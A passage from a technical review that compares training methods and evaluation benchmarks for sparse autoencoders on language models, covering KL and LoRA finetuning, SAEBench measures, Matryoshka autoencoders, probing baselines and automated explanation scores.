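The finetune cut the rise in cross-entropy by 20 to 50%. Karvonen compared it with end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B, using TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens for each method. The finetune took about half the time and matched or beat end-to-end training with 40, 80 and 160 active latents. With 20 active latents, it did worse and hadn't finished converging. With 160, even training on squared error alone did about as well as end-to-end training, so most of the advantage that Braun and colleagues saw had disappeared at that sparsity.

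Halving the time is a conservative estimate for someone training several autoencoders, because Karvonen's ordinary phase ran the whole language model and did not share activations between autoencoders. Using the totals above for 65,536 latents, finetuning for 5% of a 500-million-token run multiplies total compute by about 1.9 relative to ordinary training, compared with 19 for end-to-end training throughout. Karvonen calls the additional compute minimal, which is fair for a run of 5 billion tokens, where the factor falls to about 1.1, but less so for a short run with shared activations.

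Even a factor of 1.9 looks small if downstream loss is the quality measure. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1 from the previous section, ordinary training would need about nine times the compute to cut the added loss by 20%, and about a thousand times to halve it. The second figure is an extreme extrapolation, but it suggests that more training on squared error is a poor substitute for a little training on KL.

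McDougall and colleagues adopted the method for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders. They put an adjustable weight on the KL term, and a weight of 1 gives Karvonen's formula.

### Adapting the language model instead

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, freeze a finished autoencoder and train the language model to work better with it. They use LoRA, a standard way to finetune a large model cheaply. Each original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

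$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + A B x$$

The number of columns in $A$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the adapted model with the autoencoder spliced in and the original model without it.

TopK fixes the number of active latents (L0), so Chen and colleagues could adapt every layer around a TopK autoencoder. For JumpReLU, they adapted only the layers after the autoencoder, since changing the earlier ones could also change L0. On Google's public Gemma 2 autoencoders, 15 million tokens of adaptation closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The loss improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens.

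Chen and colleagues also timed the method against end-to-end training. They trained autoencoders with 64 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (2 billion tokens) and Llama-3.2-1B (4 billion tokens). After every tenth of the ordinary TopK run, they adapted the language model to the current autoencoder. The table shows the hours each method needed to reach a given cross-entropy with the autoencoder spliced in.

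| Target loss | TopK, then LoRA | TopK alone | End-to-end | Speed-up of LoRA over end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | | |
| 2.60 | 12 | 59 | 37 | 3.1 |
| 2.59 | 12 | not reached | 79 | 6.5 |
| 2.58 | 12 | not reached | 148 | 12.2 |
| 2.57 | 12 | not reached | 243 | 20.0 |
| 2.55–2.57 | 12–107 | not reached | not reached | none |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| 2.73 | 9 | not reached | 96 | 10.4 |
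| 2.72 | 12 | not reached | 113 | 9.1 |
| 2.71 | 19 | not reached | 135 | 7.1 |
| 2.70 | 70 | not reached | 156 | 2.2 |
| 2.67–2.70 | not reached | not reached | 156–213 | none |

On Gemma, the speed-up grows from 3 to 20 entirely because end-to-end training takes longer to reach the stricter targets. The LoRA time stays at 12 hours in all four rows, probably because the first checkpoint Chen and colleagues adapted already met all four targets. An earlier checkpoint might have reached a loss of 2.60 sooner, in which case a speed-up of 3 is too low. End-to-end training also reaches 2.60 sooner than plain TopK, in 37 hours rather than 59, even though each of its steps is slower.

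On Llama the trend reverses. Lowering the loss from 2.71 to 2.70 took the LoRA method another 51 hours but end-to-end training only 21. Only end-to-end training reached a loss below 2.70. LoRA can therefore be twenty times faster or twice as fast, or it may never reach the target, depending on the model and on a few hundredths of a nat in the target loss.

The end-to-end times are probably somewhat pessimistic. Chen and colleagues say the runs may not have converged after more than a week, and that they didn't tune the learning rate. More importantly, the comparison changes two things at once. The LoRA method spends nearly all its tokens on squared-error training, which takes less compute, and on Gemma it needs the language model's gradients only for the last 15 million tokens. The end-to-end run needs them for all 2 billion, so Chen and colleagues count about 130 times fewer backward passes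 for the LoRA method.

Karvonen's finetune has the same advantage without changing the language model. In a comparison on Gemma-2-2B, with 25 million tokens for each method, it slightly beat LoRA on every layer, clearly beat LoRA on only the layers after the autoencoder, and was a little faster. Most of the speed-up in the table therefore seems to come from computing the compute-heavy gradients only at the end of training, and relatively little from LoRA.

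### The same methods on other measures

End-to-end training used more compute than brief finetuning, but the resulting autoencoders were about equally good by cross-entropy. Karvonen also tested both kinds on SAEBench, where the end-to-end ones scored notably lower on four tests: RAVEL (changing one fact about something without disturbing others), absorption, TPP (switching off one concept's latents without harming other concepts) and SCR (removing a misleading cue from a classifier).

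Karvonen suggests that the lack of shuffling may be the cause. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the squared-error autoencoders in that comparison trained on the same unshuffled data in the same order. Karvonen also tried finetuning with batches of 2 and 32 passages and found only minor differences on the benchmarks, but this tested only the short finetune, not a full end-to-end run.

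"End-to-end" also means something different in each of these papers. Braun and colleagues used either KL alone or KL plus the error at later layers. Chen and colleagues used KL alone, with TopK. Karvonen's version includes squared error at the autoencoder's own layer. The poor SAEBench results are for Karvonen's version, and it's unclear whether they would hold for the Braun version that includes the error at later layers.

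Karvonen applied the finetune for 15 million tokens to existing autoencoders from the SAEBench collection. For ReLU autoencoders, RAVEL and sparse probing improved substantially, while SCR and TPP got worse. For TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller, with SCR and TPP improving and RAVEL getting worse. But in the TopK autoencoders that Karvonen trained from scratch, the finetune modestly lowered SCR and TPP. A researcher who chose one of these tests as the quality measure could conclude that the finetune helps or that it hurts, depending on the architecture and the starting autoencoder.

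Karvonen offers two possible reasons for the difference between architectures. ReLU autoencoders start with worse reconstructions, which may leave more to fix. The shrinkage caused by their L1 penalty may also make their latents less faithful.

LoRA raises a different problem, because it leaves the dictionary untouched. On the original model, the autoencoder's reconstruction error is exactly what it was before, and someone who only wants to study that model gains nothing. The scores below, for one TopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, describe the autoencoder together with the model it runs on:

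| SAEBench measure | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, best setting | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| SCR, average over settings | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| TPP, best setting | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| TPP, average over settings | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Sparse probing, test score | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Autointerp score | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

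The scores can change even though the dictionary is fixed, because Chen and colleagues adapted every layer, and adapting the layers before the autoencoder changes the activations it receives. If they had adapted only the layers after it, the sparse probing scores would have stayed the same, since that test does not use those layers.

The gains are uneven. SCR and TPP each require choosing how many latents to switch off, and Chen and colleagues tried seven values. Nearly all of the SCR improvement comes at 100 latents, where the score rises from 0.400 to 0.526. The average rise across the other six values is less than 0.01. TPP improved at all seven values, which is more convincing. The probing gain appears only in the test with a single latent. With two or more latents, the two models' scores are within 0.003 of each other. The paper gives no error bars for any of these scores.

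Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which means amplifying a latent to push the model towards that latent's topic. For the four latents they tested, steering raised the likelihood of text on the topic by 0.4 to 2.5 points more in the adapted model than in the original, on a scale where the unsteered likelihoods span 0 to 100. Unrelated text was largely unaffected. The test was small, but it suggests that the adapted model responds somewhat better to its latents.

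The adapted model may no longer be the one people wanted to understand. Without the autoencoder, its scores on general knowledge and language tests were mostly close to the original's or slightly higher, though Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 70.0 to 68.8. With the autoencoder in place, adaptation brings the model's later activations slightly closer to the original's. The adapted model therefore doesn't seem to reach the right predictions through computations less like the original's, which was the worry about training on KL alone.

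### An easily corrected error, or different latents?

All these methods might be fixing the same simple fault in ordinary autoencoders. Karvonen's best evidence for this is that a finetune restricted to a rank-2 correction of each of the autoencoder's matrices got more than half of the full finetune's benefit. A rank-2 correction has far too few parameters to relearn the latents one by one. For an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, it has about 136,000 per matrix, less than 0.1% of the matrix's 151 million.

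Other results fit this explanation. Small trainable layers placed after the autoencoder gave about 60% of the finetune's benefit, but adding them to an already finetuned autoencoder gave almost no further improvement. Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the layer directly after the autoencoder achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. The small gain from combining methods is weaker evidence than the rank-2 result, because the benefits of any two methods that approach the same limit will overlap, even if the methods fix different things. None of these papers identifies the fault.

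If this is right, much of the gain in downstream loss from the short methods is weak evidence about the latents, because a researcher could get it by applying a small correction to an otherwise identical dictionary. Suppose a training trick gives 20% less added loss than the baseline, but the difference disappears once both autoencoders have been finetuned. Then the trick has only saved the researcher a last step that takes little compute. Comparing both after the finetune would be a fairer test of whether the trick finds better latents, at least as far as downstream loss can measure this.

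End-to-end training from scratch reaches a similar loss with different latents, and those latents do worse on SAEBench. Karvonen points out that the benchmark itself might explain this. SAEBench gives higher scores to latents that separate concepts the way people do, but the model's own representations may be more entangled. An end-to-end autoencoder could therefore score lower because it represents the model more faithfully.

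Training on KL alone may produce latents that are truer to the model, but the available evidence leans against it. If training on KL recovered the features that the model uses, two runs with different random seeds should find roughly the same ones. Braun and colleagues found that such runs learned quite different latents, whereas ordinary autoencoders were consistent across seeds. Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same predictions, and KL doesn't distinguish between them. Adding the error at later layers to the training loss restored the consistency, and the resulting latents had explanation scores as good as those of ordinary autoencoders at a similar L0, so this version is a better candidate for being truer to the model.

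Braun and colleagues anticipated the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. They replied that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to optimize for that directly. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it doesn't make KL a fair way to compare that method with others, because an autoencoder trained to have low KL will have low KL whether or not its latents are any good. A fair comparison needs at least one measure that neither method was trained on.

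### Where downstream loss is the right measure

Downstream loss matters most for circuit analysis, which traces how particular latents cause a particular output. Researchers usually add the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ back in as an "error node" so that the model's behaviour stays the same. Karvonen notes that this node is often among the most important contributors to the output, in which case the circuit leaves part of the output's cause unexplained. A method that lowers downstream loss makes the unexplained part smaller, even if the latents are no easier to describe.

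The problem grows when several autoencoders are in the model at once, which is necessary for following a computation from layer to layer without error nodes. Each one passes its errors on to the next. On Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that splicing in seven autoencoders raised the loss to 7.83 nats, and that adapting the model around them cut it to 2.78. With three autoencoders, adaptation cut the loss from 3.55 to 2.45, which is lower than the loss with a single autoencoder and no adaptation. For this use, improving downstream loss comes close to improving what the researcher wants, and adaptation takes only 15 million tokens. Neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues tested whether the circuits themselves become more accurate.

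The test conditions also matter, because circuit analysis switches parts of a model on and off in combinations that may not have come up during training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the developers of end-to-end training, compares several ways of decomposing a small four-layer language model. It reports that end-to-end-trained methods were less robust than the paper's own new method when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training. The result needs repeating elsewhere, since it comes from one small model and the researchers were testing their own method against a rival. Still, anyone choosing an autoencoder for circuit analysis should measure downstream loss with the same set of autoencoders spliced in, and the same parts switched off, as in the planned analysis.

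## Probing and intervention benchmarks

Reconstruction error and downstream loss depend on the sum of all the active latents, so neither shows whether any one latent corresponds to a recognizable concept. Probing and intervention benchmarks test this more directly by examining a few latents at a time.

### OpenAI's probe loss

Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent in the autoencoder and kept the lowest loss:

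$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

$z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, $y$ is the label (0 or 1), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probe loss is the average over the 61 tasks. On a balanced task, a latent with no relevant information has a loss of 0.69, the same as always predicting 50%.

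On GPT-2 small, the probe loss generally improved as autoencoders got wider. Raising the number of active latents also improved it at first, but it got worse at 512 active latents, which is close to the activation's 768 dimensions. On GPT-4, the probe loss improved throughout training, although the autoencoder was trained without labels.

Part of the gain from width would appear even without any training, because a wider autoencoder offers more latents to choose from. This effect is small. Among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match to a given concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.13, compared with about 0.17 among 131,072.

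Gao and colleagues described the measure as quite noisy and said it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If a language model has no single direction for a concept that people find obvious, even an accurate autoencoder will score badly. The classifier also uses pre-activations, so it can draw on a latent that TopK would have set to zero. A good score therefore doesn't show that the latent fires when it should.

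### Tests on stored activations

The probe loss resembles the single-latent case of k-sparse probing, an older method that tests how well $k$ latents together can detect a concept. (This $k$ is unrelated to the number of active latents.) *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the standard suite, includes k-sparse probing.

Suppose the concept is "this biography describes a nurse". The program runs 4,000 labelled biographies through the language model and the autoencoder, and averages each latent over the tokens of each text. It picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between nurses and everyone else, trains a logistic classifier on them, and reports its accuracy on 1,000 new biographies. SAEBench repeats this for 35 concepts with $k$ equal to 1, 2 and 5. On Gemma-2-2B, using raw coordinates of the activation instead of latents gives an accuracy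 of only 0.65, and all the autoencoders do much better.

A probe can easily miss the fault known as feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a latent in one of Google's autoencoders that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S information.

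The sparsity objective encourages absorption because it penalizes two active latents more than one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four known features, one of which appeared only when another was present. Given the firing rates they report, a faithful dictionary would average 0.40 active latents per input and the absorbing dictionary 0.35, and both can reconstruct the input perfectly. On a plot of error against L0, the absorbing dictionary would therefore look better than the faithful one.

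To measure absorption, SAEBench trains a supervised probe for each first letter and uses k-sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter. Let $c_i$ be the amount that latent $i$ adds to the activation along the probe's direction. For a token where the main latents supply less than the full amount and other latents make up some of the difference, the score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{other}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{other}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

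If the main latent supplies three units and other latents supply one, the score is 0.25. For "short", where the main latent supplies nothing, the score is 1. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, counting tokens without absorption as 0. Chanin and colleagues' original measure also required running the language model with latents switched off, but the SAEBench version needs only stored activations.

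Two other tests check whether switching off a concept's latents removes that concept and nothing else. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced both in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In the main example, all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women, so a linear classifier trained to tell the professions apart also learns to use gender. The program finds the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero, and tests the biased classifier on data with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

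$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy at predicting profession, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ comes from a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If switching off 20 latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the ideal is 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need correlated labels. It uses one probe for each of several related classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The program switches off the latents most relevant to class $i$ and records the new accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of the probe for class $j$, whose original accuracy was $A_j$. Written in terms of drops in accuracy, the score is

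$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If switching off each class's latents costs its own probe 25 points and the other probes 2 points on average, the score is 0.23.

SCR and TPP edit stored copies of activations and pass them to a linear classifier, without running the language model on the edited activations. SAEBench also typically adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back after the edit, so only the chosen latents' contribution changes. A poor reconstruction therefore doesn't directly lower either score.

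### Editing the running model

The RAVEL benchmark runs the language model on the edited activation. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced the benchmark to test interpretability methods in general, and SAEBench adapts it to autoencoders.

In one example, the edit should make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still treat French as its language. The program encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and learns a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the edited latents and puts the result back into the model, which completes prompts about the country and the language. The final score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, and a stronger method that SAEBench trains as an upper reference scores 0.87, so the useful range is fairly narrow.

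SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error for RAVEL because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. Reconstruction quality can therefore affect RAVEL more directly than SCR or TPP.

The times below are for one autoencoder with 16,000 latents on a consumer GPU, after a setup stage that all the autoencoders share.

| Test | What it edits | Runs the language model on the edit? | Minutes |
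|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | Nothing | No | 3 |
| Absorption | Nothing | No | 26 |
| SCR | Stored activations | No | 6 |
| TPP | Stored activations | No | 2 |
| RAVEL | Activations in the running model | Yes | 45 |

### What SAEBench found

SAEBench has eight measures: these five, loss recovered, an explanation score, and an unlearning test of whether knowledge of dangerous biology can be removed without harming performance on other subjects. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using seven architectures and about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Every autoencoder trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

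Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Gated autoencoders did better on loss recovered but worse on absorption than autoencoders trained with p-annealing, which changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training. ReLU autoencoders had the worst loss recovered, but with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they had the best single-latent probing scores of any design.

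Wider autoencoders generally had better loss recovered and explanation scores, but for most architectures they did worse on absorption and SCR. Since all the runs used the same number of tokens, going from 4,000 latents to 65,000 took about sixteen times as much autoencoder compute. When the baseline gets worse with added compute, a compute multiplier has no sensible value. Someone who judged by absorption alone would conclude that the smallest autoencoder, which took the least compute to train, was also the best.

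Karvonen and colleagues think the decline comes from broad latents splitting into narrower ones. They also considered whether SCR scores fall simply because switching off 20 latents removes a smaller share of a wide autoencoder than of a narrow one. When the researchers varied the number of latents switched off from 5 to 500, most architectures still got worse with width.

A low absorption score can also come from bad training. In *SAEBench*, the December 2024 post that announced the benchmark of the same name, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than other designs. After they improved the training method, ReLU autoencoders had the most. They now believe the early result came from a high share of dead latents. An autoencoder with many dead latents behaves like a narrower one, and narrower autoencoders have less absorption.

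Many of the scores had reached most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens, so a researcher who defined "the same quality" loosely enough could stop early and claim a tenfold reduction in training tokens. Karvonen and colleagues warn that small numerical gains late in training may still bring large qualitative ones, especially in wide autoencoders.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

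The design that did best on these tests reconstructs slightly worse than its main rivals. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the latents into nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the dictionaries contain the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

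$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes, $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual extra term for dead latents. The HierarchicalTopK method described earlier also sums over partial reconstructions, but it orders latents by their strength on each token. Here the order is fixed, so the first 2,048 latents have to be useful on their own.

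This discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes much later. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smaller dictionaries lose the S information, because they don't contain the later latent that could restore it. Several terms of the summed loss therefore increase. If both latents belong to the same group, the loss does not prevent absorption between them.

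Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, both with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The 50% increase in training time is for five nested dictionaries and depends on how many there are. Very little of the increase seems to come from extra arithmetic. The sample code in the paper adds each group's contribution to a running total, so it multiplies by each decoder column only once, as an ordinary autoencoder does. The overhead probably comes from splitting one large operation into several smaller ones. It would therefore be almost zero when measured in FLOPs but 50% when measured in hours, at least until someone writes faster code.

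If the quality measure is reconstruction error, Matryoshka training is a cost with no return. The normalized MSE rises from 0.28 to 0.30. With the floor and exponent of OpenAI's GPT-4 curve, the compute multiplier is

$$M = \left(\frac{0.28-0.09}{0.30-0.09}\right)^{1/0.084} \approx 0.3$$

BatchTopK would need only about 30% of its compute to match the Matryoshka error. Matryoshka training also takes 1.5 times as long, which lowers the net multiplier to 0.2, so by this measure it needs five times as much compute for the same quality. This figure is rough because the curve comes from a different model and the published percentages are rounded. Matryoshka compares more favorably on downstream loss. At larger L0s, the two designs raise the language model's loss by similar amounts, so its only disadvantage is the extra training time.

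Matryoshka training reduces absorption roughly tenfold for the same 50% extra compute. BatchTopK can't match this by using more compute to train a wider autoencoder, since greater width makes its absorption worse. For someone who wants 65,000 latents that separate concepts cleanly, Matryoshka training looks worth the extra compute.

A Matryoshka autoencoder can also replace a sweep over several widths, which Bussmann and colleagues describe as the currently recommended practice. Compared with training only the largest autoencoder, training a separate one at each of the five nested sizes would take about 1.8 times the autoencoder compute, while training one Matryoshka autoencoder takes about 1.5 times as long. The replacement isn't exact, though, because the smaller dictionaries inside a Matryoshka autoencoder explain less variance than separately trained ones.

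SAEBench shows a similar pattern across more measures. At L0s between 40 and 200, Karvonen and colleagues rate Matryoshka autoencoders best on five of its eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. (The updated web post rates them only "near best" on sparse probing.) On loss recovered at L0s below 100, Matryoshka autoencoders came fifth of seven. Their advantage is clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. They have no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, which the researchers attribute to the smaller model's weaker grasp of the concepts in the test.

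There are two reasons to discount the count of five. Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the Matryoshka paper and the benchmark, and Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SCR and TPP fail basic validity checks. Of the remaining results, the one for absorption is the strongest because the difference is so large, but the test covers only the first letters of words. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

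Experiments with the training loss suggest that researchers can choose how much reconstruction to give up. Bussmann and colleagues found that, compared with five groups, three gave better loss recovered but worse absorption and SCR, while ten gave slightly better absorption but much worse loss recovered. Giving more weight to the full dictionary's error brought downstream loss back to about the BatchTopK level, again with worse absorption and SCR. A researcher who tuned the number of groups by reconstruction alone would probably end up with a single group, which is BatchTopK and has no nesting.

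### Does an autoencoder have to beat a supervised probe?

Some researchers object to judging autoencoders by probing, because simpler methods do it better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification datasets and compared probes on autoencoder latents with ordinary classifiers on raw activations, mainly for Gemma-2-9B. They expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, so they also tested with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

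Their main comparison tests whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods helps a practitioner. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on unseen test data. With plentiful, balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. Adding autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or test data is shifted, so in those cases they compared the probes directly. Plain logistic regression did better on average.

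One latent responded to the English phrase "living room" rather than to the concept. It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English prompts, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. Probes that read the latents only at the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all the tokens, through a classifier that learns which ones to weight.

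A benchmark can be useful for comparing autoencoders even if none of them beats a supervised method. Logistic regression uses labels to find the best direction in the whole activation, whereas an autoencoder has to learn its directions before anyone has chosen a concept to probe for. A probing score shows whether the autoencoder has a separate latent for that concept, and a better autoencoder should have one for more concepts, even if a supervised probe always scores higher. Karvonen and colleagues say that baselines outperform autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks, and that they kept those tasks to cover a wider range of criteria. They describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. The stated goal of the paper that introduced SCR and TPP is likewise to measure progress in autoencoders, not to improve on the best methods for erasing concepts.

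This reply seems right for choosing between two training methods. The objection still matters for deciding whether to train an autoencoder at all, and it weakens the case for treating a gain in probing accuracy as valuable in itself. SAEBench's 35 probing tasks also cover few latents. With one latent per concept, they examine at most 35 of 65,536, about 0.05%. A more efficient training method could damage many of the other latents without changing the score.

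Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs with each other. The designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024, and all had about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs tended to do slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, although reconstruction had clearly improved over the same period. If probing is the quality measure, these results give little reason to spend extra compute on any of the newer designs.

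## Explanation scores, random baselines and repeatability

Probing leaves nearly all of a wide autoencoder's latents unexamined. Explanation scores start from the latent instead of a labelled concept, so researchers can score a random sample of latents and estimate how much of the dictionary a person could understand.

### How a language model scores a latent

The usual method is called automated interpretability, or autointerp, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a typical version. The researchers picked 200 random latents from each autoencoder, excluding dead ones. For each latent, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description of the latent. They assembled 100 test passages, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini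 read the description and guessed which passages activate the latent. The autointerp score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Scores like this can favor descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" has perfect recall because it covers every case where the latent fires, but poor precision because it also covers many where the latent doesn't. An earlier OpenAI scoring method, which depended mostly on recall, gave this explanation a high score.

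A test with equal numbers of activating and random passages has much the same weakness. Suppose "stop" appears in one passage in 200 and the latent fires on a tenth of those. All 50 activating passages contain the word, so the judge gets them right. On average, only about 0.2 of the 50 random passages contain it, so the judge gets nearly all of those right, and the description scores above 99%. In ordinary text, the judge would be wrong nine times out of ten when it predicted that the latent fires. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific. Autointerp is therefore a weak test of techniques meant to provide more latents for the same compute.

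### Token patterns instead of descriptions

Checking precision properly means running the judge over a lot of text. This is expensive with GPT-4, so Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which writes explanations as short token patterns. For each activating passage, the program finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at no less than half its original strength. For the latent above, that would be "don't stop" rather than "stop". The program then replaces earlier tokens with padding, one position at a time, and records a wildcard wherever the latent still fires. It builds the pattern from up to 16 activations and measures recall on another 16. Matching patterns takes very little compute, which makes it practical to measure precision.

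By this measure, TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents at the same width and a similar L0, with only slightly worse precision. Autoencoders with more latents in total and fewer active ones were the easiest to explain. Probe loss improved with more active latents, up to a point, so the two measures give different best values of L0. N2G scores can also be misleadingly high when many latents fire on a large share of tokens, because such latents are trivial to explain. An autoencoder with 2,048 latents and 512 active did well for this reason.

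Gao and colleagues also combined explanations with downstream loss. They used each N2G pattern to simulate its latent's value $s$, and multiplied it by the factor that brings it closest to the true value $a$:

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The program decodes the simulated latents, inserts the result into GPT-2 and measures the language-model loss. Missed firings and false alarms both raise the loss, and missed firings matter more when the latent fires often. The best autoencoders on this test beat a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, but the explanations still failed to capture most of what the real latents contribute.

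This combined measure is appealing because an autoencoder can do well only if its latents are both describable and sufficient to run the model. Its weakness is that N2G captures only simple patterns, so a training method that found more abstract latents, such as one for sadness, could score worse than a method that found latents for particular phrases.

### The compute used by the judge

Autointerp scoring itself takes a lot of compute. If each passage has 128 tokens, the judge processes about 15,000 tokens per latent, or 3 million for a sample of 200 latents. *Aligned Training* uses Gemma 3 27B as its judge, which takes about 54 billion FLOPs per token. With a judge of that size, scoring 200 latents would take about 14% as much compute as training an autoencoder with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. Scoring every latent would take about 50 times the training compute.

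Leaving the compute used for labelling out of an efficiency comparison matters little if both methods have the same number of latents and the researcher scores only a sample. It matters more if the researcher wants a description of every latent. For example, labelling all the latents of the eight-expert Switch autoencoder takes eight times as much compute as labelling those of its FLOP-matched TopK baseline, and the extra compute could easily outweigh the saving in training.

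### Autoencoders with random parts

A more serious problem is that high explanation scores don't require a trained language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders get similar scores whether the model is trained or has random weights. The paper suggests that the text may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders extract, and that a random network preserves or amplifies it.

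*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the autoencoder instead. The researchers trained three restricted versions alongside each normal one, with the same data and settings. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | What still trains | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
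|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder; decoder columns only near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | Decoder and firing thresholds | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the soft-frozen version, each decoder column must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.88 on autointerp, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder, but the researchers ran autointerp only once. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

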